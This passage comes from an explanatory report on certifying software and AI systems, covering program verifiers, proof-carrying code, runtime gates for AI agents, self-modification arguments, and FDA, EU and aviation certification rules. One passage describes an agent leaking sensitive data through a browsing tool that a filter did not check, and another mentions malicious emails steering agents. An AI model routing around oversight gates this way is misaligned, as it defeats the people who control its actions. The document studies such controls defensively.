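However, the checker also rejects some compliant programs, such as one that calls the bank directly but first checks that the amount is at most $500. Pérez-Acle measured this kind of loss on tiny machines that a computer can classify exactly. A checker that admits only machines with no forbidden action anywhere admitted 71.9% of the compliant machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For the secrecy requirement, the share admitted by a similarly crude checker fell from 35.3% to 10.9%, though more sophisticated checkers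 would reject fewer compliant machines.

Linux uses this approach for eBPF programs, which users load into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. A bug there could crash the whole machine. Before a program runs, a verifier in the kernel follows its possible paths and rejects it unless it can show that the program finishes and never accesses memory it shouldn't. The verifier also rejects programs that would require it to examine more than a million instructions, so developers sometimes have to rewrite correct code until it passes. It can also accept unsafe programs by mistake. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul took control of a Linux machine by exploiting an error in how the verifier tracked the possible values of a number.

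### Proofs and budgets

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, admits more programs. The supplier attaches a proof that the program meets the requirement, and the recipient runs the program only if a small checker accepts the proof. The program that checks the amount before calling the bank has a short proof, so the recipient can now run it.

A proof can always be checked in finite time, but the search for one may never end. The programs with a valid proof form a confirmable set, which leaves out infinitely many compliant programs. As with the proofs Hasan wants attached to each output, the supplier has to find the proof, but this doesn't make any more programs provable. In the refund office, the supplier is the agent, which would have to write a proof for every program that handles money.

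An execution budget changes the requirement instead. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs submitted by strangers, charges for each step of computation and stops a program when its prepaid "gas" runs out. If the refund office stops every program after a million steps, "never overpay" becomes "do not overpay in the first million steps". The office can check this for a given claim by running the program on it.

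Limiting the number of steps a program may take can replace a requirement with a worse one. A duty to answer every customer eventually becomes a duty to answer within the limit, so a program that needs one more step now breaks it. Ethereum undoes the changes made by a program that runs out of gas, but a refund office cannot unsend an email. The limit must also cover everything the agent does, because if one program can leave notes in a file for the next, they can split a long computation between them.

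### Blocking the action instead of judging the program

A runtime monitor blocks a forbidden action when the program attempts it, so nobody has to predict what the program will do. But the monitor changes the program's behaviour, so a certificate can cover the program only when it runs with the monitor.

The table compares how the approaches treat four programs, each of which handles one given claim.

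| Program | Approved calls only | Proof required | Budget of a million steps | Payment monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays through the capped function | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| Checks that the amount is at most $500, then calls the bank | refused | runs | runs | runs |
| Pays $600 if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture | refused | refused unless someone proves the conjecture | runs, then stops at the limit | runs, but cannot pay the $600 |
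| Pays $600 at once | refused | refused | refused after a trial run | runs, but cannot pay the $600 |

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program and stops it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules for which every violation happens at a definite step. "Never pay more than $500" is such a rule. "Eventually answer every customer" is not, because it is never too late to answer. Such a monitor cannot enforce secrecy either, because a leak is a difference between two possible runs and the monitor observes only one. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider added in 2006 that some procedure must also be able to confirm every violation. Monitors therefore suit rules like the $500 refund limit, where a procedure can confirm any violation but cannot confirm compliance.

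A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more rules than a gate that must allow or block each action immediately. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation email. The monitor can hold each payment until the program sends the email, then release both. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that the gate cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the payment, the email may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with programs that would have sent the email.

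### Gates for AI agents

Ray studies gates between an AI agent and its tools, such as email and bank transfers. A good gate blocks every violation and never interferes with a compliant sequence of actions. Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine, from the actions so far, whether the next one would break the rule.

One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would take the total over the cap. The refund office can likewise keep a total for each order to stop an agent from splitting a $900 refund into two payments of $450. The gate blocks the second payment, whichever program requests it. Checking each program's text would not be enough, because two programs could each make one payment.

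The theorem assumes that the gate can recognise a violation without error. That is reasonable for rules about sums of money, but not for a rule against emailing personal data to strangers, because a language model or another fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal data. The gate then misses some violations and blocks some harmless emails. Ray shows that there is a best possible trade-off between these errors for any given information about an email, and that adding more judges that see the same information cannot improve on it. Calibrating the gate on past violations can keep the expected rate of misses below a chosen level, but sometimes only by blocking everything. This guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble past ones, and an attacker can break that assumption by rewording the email.

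Someone also has to write the policy. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes one for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts work, so a malicious email that the agent reads later cannot influence it. An enforcer checks every tool call against the policy and returns refusals to the agent, which can try something else. The user doesn't have to keep approving actions, but the enforcement is only as good as the model's interpretation of what the user wanted.

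The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are ordinary code that inspects the proposed call and the current database. If a gate crashes, the call goes through, so that gate faults do not block legitimate work. A certified payment gate should instead block the call if it crashes, because otherwise anyone who can crash it can get any refund approved.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that consult a policy checker voluntarily from systems in which every action has to pass through it. Only the second kind enforces the policy, while an instruction in the agent's prompt just makes violations less likely. The paper's claim that rules about earlier steps can only be enforced while the agent runs is too strong. If a company admits only programs that obtain an approval before their single payment call, it has enforced the order of those steps in advance. The claim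 is more plausible for an agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last.

A gate also has to cover every route to the outside world. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent whose outgoing emails pass through a filter for sensitive data. The agent fetches such data from a database and leaks it by opening a web address that contains it, using a browsing tool that the filter does not check. McCann therefore builds the gate into a programming language in which programs can act only by making explicit requests. A separate component allows each request, denies it or passes it to a person, and records the decision. McCann has machine-checked proofs that, in a model of this language, no action happens without an approved request.

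The records also let a company replay last week's requests under a new policy, which McCann presents as a way to see what would have happened. This works for a single request but less well for a whole week because, as Ray points out, blocking an action changes what the agent tries next. If the new policy had blocked a request on Monday, the agent might have made different requests on Tuesday.

### When doing nothing is not safe

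Gates work well for refunds because blocking a payment never breaks a spending limit. A car travelling at 100 km/h has no equally harmless option. Engineers handle this with runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one brings the system too close to danger. Lui Sha described a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the control laws of the older 747.

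Suppose a neural network controls a car's speed, and a simple program brakes at full force if the car gets too close to an obstacle its radar detects. A situation is recoverable if the program can still stop the car in time. Engineers have to prove that the program will do so from every recoverable situation. They also have to prove that the situation stays recoverable whatever the network does before the next check. They don't have to prove anything about the network, however large it is.

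Choosing when to switch is the difficult part. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take 0.4 seconds to react, the car travels another 11 metres first, so the braking program must take over at least 60 metres before the obstacle. If it takes over at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 44 km/h, even though the program works perfectly.

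The proof also depends on assumptions about the road. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared, taking over at 60 metres leads to a collision at about 70 km/h, because the car needs 108 metres to stop. Engineers could set the takeover distance to 108 metres for all conditions, but on dry roads the car would then brake needlessly for obstacles that the network would have handled well.

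The takeover may also never happen if the monitor relies on the same network to detect pedestrians, because it will miss the ones the network misses. This is why the example uses radar. Stopping is not always safe either, for instance in a tunnel with a lorry close behind. An aircraft cannot stop, so its simple controller must be able to keep it flying.

### Building AI from proved operations

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose applying restricted construction to AI as a whole. They argue that because no procedure can judge every AI system, developers should build systems only from a finite set of components proved to have the desired property and operations proved to preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

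Their clearest example is the property of always finishing a computation. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so it always finishes, and so does any finite chain of such networks. An agent that calls a network in a loop may run forever, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest limiting the number of final states to about 32 so that human experts can examine each one.

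For a system that always finishes, a second component, the judge, can inspect each output before release. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. The combined system's output then passes the judge's check on every input, however bad the network is. For the refund agent, the judge compares the amount with $500, and the default is to pay nothing.

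This guarantee is real but covers less than the word "alignment" suggests. Finishing is unusually easy to preserve when operations are combined. If each order has a $500 limit, two operations that each pay $450 respect it separately but break it when run one after the other for the same order. The developer would need a separate proof that each way of combining operations preserves the limit. No single default works for the car, because braking and not braking are each sometimes wrong, and choosing correctly between them is the original problem.

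Melo and colleagues also write that once a system is sure to finish, its other properties are decidable. This is true for inputs of a fixed length, which they assume in their main example, but not in general. In a variant of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program pays $600 to customer number *n* only if a certain computation stops within *n* steps. The program finishes for every customer, but it obeys the refund limit if and only if the computation never stops. Even when properties are decidable, checking them may take too long. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer that checked a billion cases a second would need 38 million years to check that many.

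The largest gap is that Melo and colleagues assume someone has already written a judge, a program that decides whether any output is acceptable. They acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. A judge for the refund limit takes one line of code, but nobody knows how to write one for "give good medical advice". A system built around a bad judge would satisfy that judge as reliably as it would a good one.

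### Proof is getting cheaper

Until recently, most companies could not afford to prove even ordinary software correct. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries.

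The proofs start from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Each test became a formal statement that no input can make the test program crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof for the proof checker Rocq, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including one in the library libexpat that could make a program write past the end of its memory.

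*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports proofs that the compiled code of each of 239 fuzz-test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not have established this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The theorem is about a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or phones use. It covers only single-threaded test programs and the parts of a library that they reach, so another program that calls the library differently may still crash. Claude had to repair some of the code first, and in those cases the proof holds only for the repaired version. The proofs also don't show that a library gives the right answers. A library for reading dates could get every date wrong and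 never crash. The seL4 project proved much more than the absence of crashes, so the comparison with its 20 person-years overstates how much less work proof now takes.

AI can also prove deeper properties. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google describe how AI agents proved properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, including that it authenticates the people in a conversation and that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. A human guided the writing of the specifications, and the agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the proof checker Lean accepted.

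These results matter for the components around a large language model. A company could now reasonably expect a proof that its payment gate works as specified, and an agent could attach proofs to many of the programs it writes. The results do not bring a proof about the model itself much closer, because none of the software they cover is a neural network.

### What the proof does not cover

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the Signal project supports it. The project's 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 unproved lines that specify the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. Lean can find mistakes in the proofs but not in the requirements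 in the specification.

Suppose Claude proves that the refund office's payment gate never allows a transfer with an amount above 500. The agent then refunds a customer in Kuwait 500 dinars, about $1,600. Another customer receives a $900 gift voucher through the marketing system, which bypasses the gate. The proof is still correct because it only covers a number in one program, but the company's rule is about money leaving the company.

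To find these problems, someone who knows what the refund policy is for has to read the requirement and notice that it mentions neither currencies nor vouchers. Proving the gate again with a better tool would not reveal either problem. Such a reading is feasible for a one-line requirement but much harder for one of 26,000 lines.

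## Certifying a system that will change, and the case of medical devices

A certificate applies to one version of a system. Suppose the refund company has a proof that its payment gate blocks every transfer above $500. If a programmer later changes one character, turning "greater than" into "less than", the gate will block small refunds and allow large ones. The proof is still correct for the old program, but the company no longer runs that program.

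With ordinary software, an assessor can evaluate a new version before the company installs it. Gumbau Mezquita argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such an assessment cannot give lasting assurance about an AI system that rewrites itself.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

In the argument, self-modification is a computation on programs. A program's text can be read as a number, x. A fixed procedure, Φ, which always finishes, turns x into Φ(x), the number of the next version. Applying Φ again gives the version after that.

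Under a duty to answer every customer, a program keeps its compliance status if it and its successor both fulfil the duty or both break it. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike, so whether a program keeps its status depends only on its behaviour. He also assumes that the idle program, which breaks the duty, has a successor that breaks it too, and that at least one compliant program has a non-compliant successor. Some programs therefore keep their status and others do not, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can always tell which.

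He concludes from this that even an algorithm given the fact that the current version is safe cannot decide whether the next one will be. Lasting certification would then be possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. He defines such a system as narrow, so a developer would have to choose between generality and a lasting certificate.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, as the paper's own example shows. In terms of the refund office, Φ produces a successor that treats the first customer as before and never answers anyone else, so every successor breaks the duty. Anyone who knows that the current version complies can therefore tell that the next one will not. The undecidable question is whether the current version complies.

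The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of modification. Suppose an agent pays nothing and, on request, prints the program that will replace it. The current version clearly obeys the refund limit, but the replacement could be any program, and no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it obeys the limit.

Even then, a regulator does not have to judge them all, because it can refuse each update until the developer supplies a proof or passes a fresh assessment. Gumbau Mezquita objects that nobody can redo the certificate before the change, but Φ is computable, so the developer can produce the next version without switching it on and have it assessed first. If the assessment is inconclusive, the old version stays in use.

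The choice between generality and lasting certification also depends on an unusual definition of generality. An agent that has a frozen model but can write and run any program is general in the ordinary sense, even though its own program never changes. An agent that can move money only through a capped payment function keeps changing as it rewrites its emails, but every version obeys the cap. The paper acknowledges that restricting the permitted modifications can take a system outside the theorem, though this somewhat reduces the system's ability to improve itself.

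### Supervisors and finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI system to supervise the first only moves the certification problem to the supervisor. A weaker supervisor can inspect only part of the system's behaviour, so it will miss violations in the rest. A supervisor able to judge all of it would also have to be a general, self-modifying system, and would need a supervisor of its own. Adding more supervisors would therefore always leave the last one uncertified.

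This is a fair warning about towers of self-modifying supervisors, but a supervisor need not modify itself. A small proof checker can stay unchanged for years and still check proofs about far more complicated programs. The claim that a weaker supervisor must miss violations assumes that the supervisor only observes responses to a limited set of inputs. Like Agarwal's argument about queries, the claim doesn't cover a checker that reads the program.

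Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite hardware does not avoid the formal limits on certification, even though anyone can in principle search a finite machine exhaustively. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which states that no procedure can list exactly those statements of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not" and "for every object") that are true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as memory cells and their connections.

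The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, we can write a statement that describes a record of its run from the first step to the last. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the program stops, so the statement that no such record exists is true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that listed every statement true in all finite structures would eventually confirm that each program that runs forever never stops, which no algorithm can do.

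A certifier, however, only has to assess one machine, not every possible machine. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the question is decidable for any single finite structure, though the search may take impractically long. He replies that a self-modifying system could change its configuration, but the certifier can require an assessment of the new configuration too.

The more serious obstacle is that a system can change faster than assessors can evaluate it. If an assessment takes 30 days and a developer releases a version every week, four newer versions exist by the time it ends. The developer can either run versions that nobody has finished assessing or keep customers on an old version with known faults that the newer ones fix. A system that learns in use is even harder to certify because every case it handles may change it, so two hospitals that install identical software could soon be running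 different programs.

### Approving a change in advance

US medical device law deals with this by letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes before the maker has made them. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes three main routes to market. In the most common, 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is mainly for the riskiest devices.

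A device maker must normally file a new submission with the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The agency explains what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

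1. In the description of modifications, the maker specifies each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach.
2. In the modification protocol, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
3. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and shows how the tests address the risks.

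Before releasing an update, the maker checks that the plan covers it and that the new version has passed the protocol. If both are true, the maker records the result and releases the update without asking the FDA again. If the version fails, or the plan does not cover the change, the maker will probably need a new submission. Releasing the version anyway would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek to seize it. A plan can also cover updates that software makes automatically, including those to a device that learns in use.

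The FDA approves a test that each new version must pass before it goes to patients, so the agency doesn't have to predict whether every possible successor will be safe. The weak point is that the maker runs the test and can release a version before the agency sees the results.

The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. Few devices have a plan so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices counted for 2024, or 16.7%, had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

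### One device and its update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. IMVARIA staff took part in the study.

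Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If those data are missing, the software uses version 1. The plan uses older terms, calling the permitted changes "pre-specifications" and the method an "algorithm change protocol".

The protocol required version 2 to meet the same minimums as the original, with sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) above 30% and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears) above 80%. Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1, meaning the data had to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more in either measure.

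Both versions read the scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83, three more than version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, three fewer than version 1. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from 1.2 percentage points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed. This result does not establish that version 2 is better, but the plan did not require it to be.

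Comparing each update with the originally authorised version, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues did, prevents losses in sensitivity from accumulating. If each version only had to come within 10 points of the one before, three updates could lower sensitivity by nearly 30 points. Later updates also need new test cases, because a maker that tries 20 candidate updates on the same patients will tend to choose a version that performs well on those patients by chance.

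### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead defines the changes that end a certificate's validity. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

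The Act has an exception, much like the American plan, for systems that keep learning in use. Changes to such a system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. An update like Fibresolve's could qualify if the documentation covered the new inputs.

The definition is awkward to apply to unplanned changes, because the provider has to know whether a change affects compliance before it can know whether it must have compliance assessed. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, lowers the threshold to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. This is closer to the American test of whether a change could significantly affect safety, and it is much easier to apply before the assessment is done.

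### When only the surroundings change

A device can also perform worse while its software stays the same. A hospital may buy new scanners, or its doctors may start referring a different group of patients. If the new scanners or patients fall outside the operating domain, the certificate no longer covers the device's use. If the domain was described loosely, the certificate may seem to cover the new conditions although nobody tested them.

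Fibresolve's results show how large the effect can be. The table gives its sensitivity in different groups from the same study. The figures for "other scans" are calculated from the patient counts.

| Patients with the disease | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thin-slice diagnostic scans, the intended use | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Other scans | 28% | 33% |
| All scans | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Lung capacity above 75% of the predicted value | 11.8% | 11.8% |

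A hospital that began using the software on thicker slices might see the software's sensitivity fall by almost half. A clinic that began sending patients earlier, while their lungs still worked well, could expect the software to find fewer than one case in eight. The groups are small and may differ in other ways, so the scans may not explain the whole gap between the first two rows. The figures also come from comparing patients within one study, not from tracking one hospital over time. But they show that the overall figure depends heavily on who is scanned and how.

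Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of positive results that are correct changes with how common the disease is. In the study, 27.7% of patients had the disease, and 58.7% of version 2's positive results were correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients had it, about 29% of the software's positive results would be correct.

A change plan applies only when the maker modifies the device, so it does not catch performance drift that occurs without a modification. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's quality rules have a similar gap, because a design change triggers new verification but drift without a design change does not. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, draft FDA guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring plans to detect such drift after a device is on sale.

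Monitoring is difficult when the true diagnosis arrives late or never. In the Fibresolve study, 94.7% of patients had surgical tissue to confirm their diagnosis, but most hospitals cannot operate on patients solely to verify the software's results. They can more easily watch for warning signs, such as changes in slice thickness, patients' ages or the share of positive results. Responsibility for monitoring remains unsettled. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening".

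### Devices whose outputs nobody can list

Fibresolve gives one of two answers, so a tester can check each result against the diagnosis. A device built on a generative model may accept any question and reply with any text. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

The agency's advisory committee on digital health discussed such devices in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when it focused on mental health. The FDA proposed no specific policy after either meeting. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and does not commit the agency to anything.

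The paper ranks risk by how much the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Since nobody can test every possible input and output, the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The device would first undergo standard benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device alongside doctors without letting it affect care.

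The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam can test a sample of a doctor's knowledge because people who answer those questions well usually know related things too, but this is less clearly true of language models. A device can also change soon after it passes in a way a doctor does not, because its maker may rely on a model that another company can update. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the maker would have to evaluate the finished device, whoever supplied the model. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which device makers could cite in their applications.

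The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has allowed for this trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. A pilot programme called TEMPO already goes further by letting companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

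Lenz's main criticism is that the paper discusses how to test these devices without explaining how a maker should derive the acceptance criteria. More monitoring would not solve this, because even a clinic that records every conversation a therapy agent has still needs a requirement that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by November 2026. Rules may take years. The agency published its first discussion paper on updates to AI devices in 2019 and finalised its guidance on change plans only in December 2024, although it had authorised the first plans as early as 2020.

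## How aircraft and road vehicles are certified

Aviation regulators judge flight-control software mainly by how its makers developed and checked it, because no one can test it for the billions of hours that its target failure rate would require. Regulators also cannot accept much uncertainty before the first flight and rely on closer monitoring afterwards, because one software fault could bring down an aircraft full of people.

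### From a failure rate to a list of objectives

Following the ARP4754 guideline, engineers first list every function of the whole aircraft, work out the worst effect of each function's failure, and set a target failure rate based on how severe that effect is. The DO-178C standard then specifies which objectives software developers must meet.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
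|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous, with a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major, with injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor inconvenience | 1 in 1,000, as a guide | D | 26 |
| None | none | E | 0 |

Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design meets its target from the failure rates of its parts. Software does not wear out. A bug causes a failure every time the program receives the input that triggers it, and nobody knows how often that will be. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to software at any level. The calculation for the flight controls covers only broken parts, and engineers rely on the Level A objectives to make bugs rare enough.

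Aviation regulators set a numerical limit for a function, but nobody measures the software against it. Aviation therefore only partly supports Levy and Perl, who cite it as evidence that regulators can hold complex systems to verifiable numerical limits. The certificate they propose, with a measured bound on a network's failure rate, would go beyond what regulators require of ordinary flight software.

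Many of the objectives concern tracing between requirements, code and tests. For example, if an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, are required to open only on the ground, a reviewer must be able to find the lines of code that implement this requirement and the tests that check it. Code must also be traceable back to requirements. The developer has to justify or remove any line that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody asked for.

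Other objectives concern test coverage. Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests ran. Suppose the program opens the reversers if the radar altimeter reads zero and either the wheels are turning or they carry weight. At Level C, every statement must run at least once, which takes one test here. At Level B, the whole condition must also be true in at least one test and false in at least one other, which takes two. At Level A, the tests must also show that each of the three parts can change the outcome by itself, which takes four of the eight possible true/false combinations.

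This software has an excellent safety record, but that depends on what counts as a software failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor reading. The software did what its requirements specified. In its analysis of the system, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the problem, and so had underestimated the danger. DO-178C could not have corrected this error, because it only covers whether software meets its given requirements.

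### Why the objectives fail for a neural network

These objectives reveal little about a neural network, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. They point out that a single test can achieve 100% code coverage of a network, because every input passes through every neuron.

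The two-unit braking network from the discussion of exact verification shows the problem. It brakes at 9 − a − b metres per second squared, where a = ReLU(x + 1), b = ReLU(1 − x) and x is the pedestrian's sideways position. The braking must be at least 5. Suppose training had gone wrong and produced a = ReLU(4x + 1) instead.

| Pedestrian's position x | Braking, correct network | Braking, faulty network |
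|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| −2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |

A test at 0 runs every line of the program. A second test at −2 switches the first unit off, so the two tests cover both outcomes of the only decision in the code, whether a unit is on. They achieve the coverage required for Level A, and the faulty network passes both, but it does not brake at all for a pedestrian at 2.

Code coverage works for ordinary programs because different behaviour usually comes from different lines of code. In a neural network, the same few lines of arithmetic produce all the behaviour, and the differences come from the weights.

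Tracing fails for a related reason. An engineer can say what each number in a two-unit network is for, but in a network with a million weights, no single weight stands for "recognise a pedestrian in the rain", and changing one slightly alters the output for many images. Often nobody has written the detailed requirement that a weight could trace to, because the training images take its place. Exact proofs can partly make up for this in networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, but not in large ones that process camera images.

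### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". The maker has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model performs as required, tolerates small disturbances and works on data not used in its training. Much of the scrutiny applied to code under DO-178C therefore shifts to the data and the training.

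The maker first defines the operating domain. EASA distinguishes the domain of the whole system from the narrower one in which the learned component must work. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) treat these definitions as central to the approach because every later step refers to them.

The maker of a network that finds the runway in a camera image might list five kinds of light, six kinds of weather, four runway surfaces and ten ranges of distance, which gives 1,200 combinations. With 100 images of each, the maker needs 120,000 images, and a reviewer can quickly see if there are none of a snowy runway at dusk. The maker must also check that the labels are correct and that the images represent real operations. This approach is better than collecting whatever images are available, but the list contains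 only the factors somebody thought of. The network may fail because of a factor nobody listed, such as a straight road beside the runway.

After training, the maker measures performance on separate test data and documents how it produced that exact version of the model. The maker also has to show that the model performs no worse after being converted to run on the aircraft's computer.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than on the data already used. Suppose the runway network fails on 50 of 10,000 independent test images, or 0.5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true failure rate on images from the same source is below about 2% with 99% confidence. That might be enough for a system that advises a pilot who can see the runway, but it is nowhere near enough for a function that must not fail more than once in a billion hours. Bounds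 calculated from the training data and the size of the network are usually weaker, and for large networks the classical formulas often give a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project, MLEAP, that looked for concrete ways to meet such objectives.

EASA accepts that a maker may not be able to meet all of the agency's objectives for AI systems. In that case, the maker should add protection against the remaining risk, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup system (a form of runtime assurance). The maker must also keep analysing data from service to detect and correct problems.

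EASA's 2024 guidance excludes learned components from Levels A and B for now, because no accepted evidence exists for some of the hardest objectives at those levels. Makers may use models trained without labelled examples only at Level D. They also may not lower the level of an item inside the learned component, a restriction EASA will revisit as experience grows.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their decisions. EASA is less strict, requiring makers to explain how a system reaches its results only as far as practicable and letting other safeguards make up for some of what they can't explain. The pilots' condition would exclude most large networks, however well they performed. EASA's is more workable but depends heavily on the safeguards being independent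 of the network.

### The 2025 proposal and an unfinished standard

EASA published its first proposed AI rules (NPA 2025-07) on 10 November 2025. EASA says they set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

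The first proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that act while a person oversees them and can intervene. This classification by autonomy is separate from the software levels A to E. A system that only advises the pilot may still be safety-critical if the pilot has no time to check the advice.

Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not answered them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Meanwhile, EASA (2026) published a draft of the next edition of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

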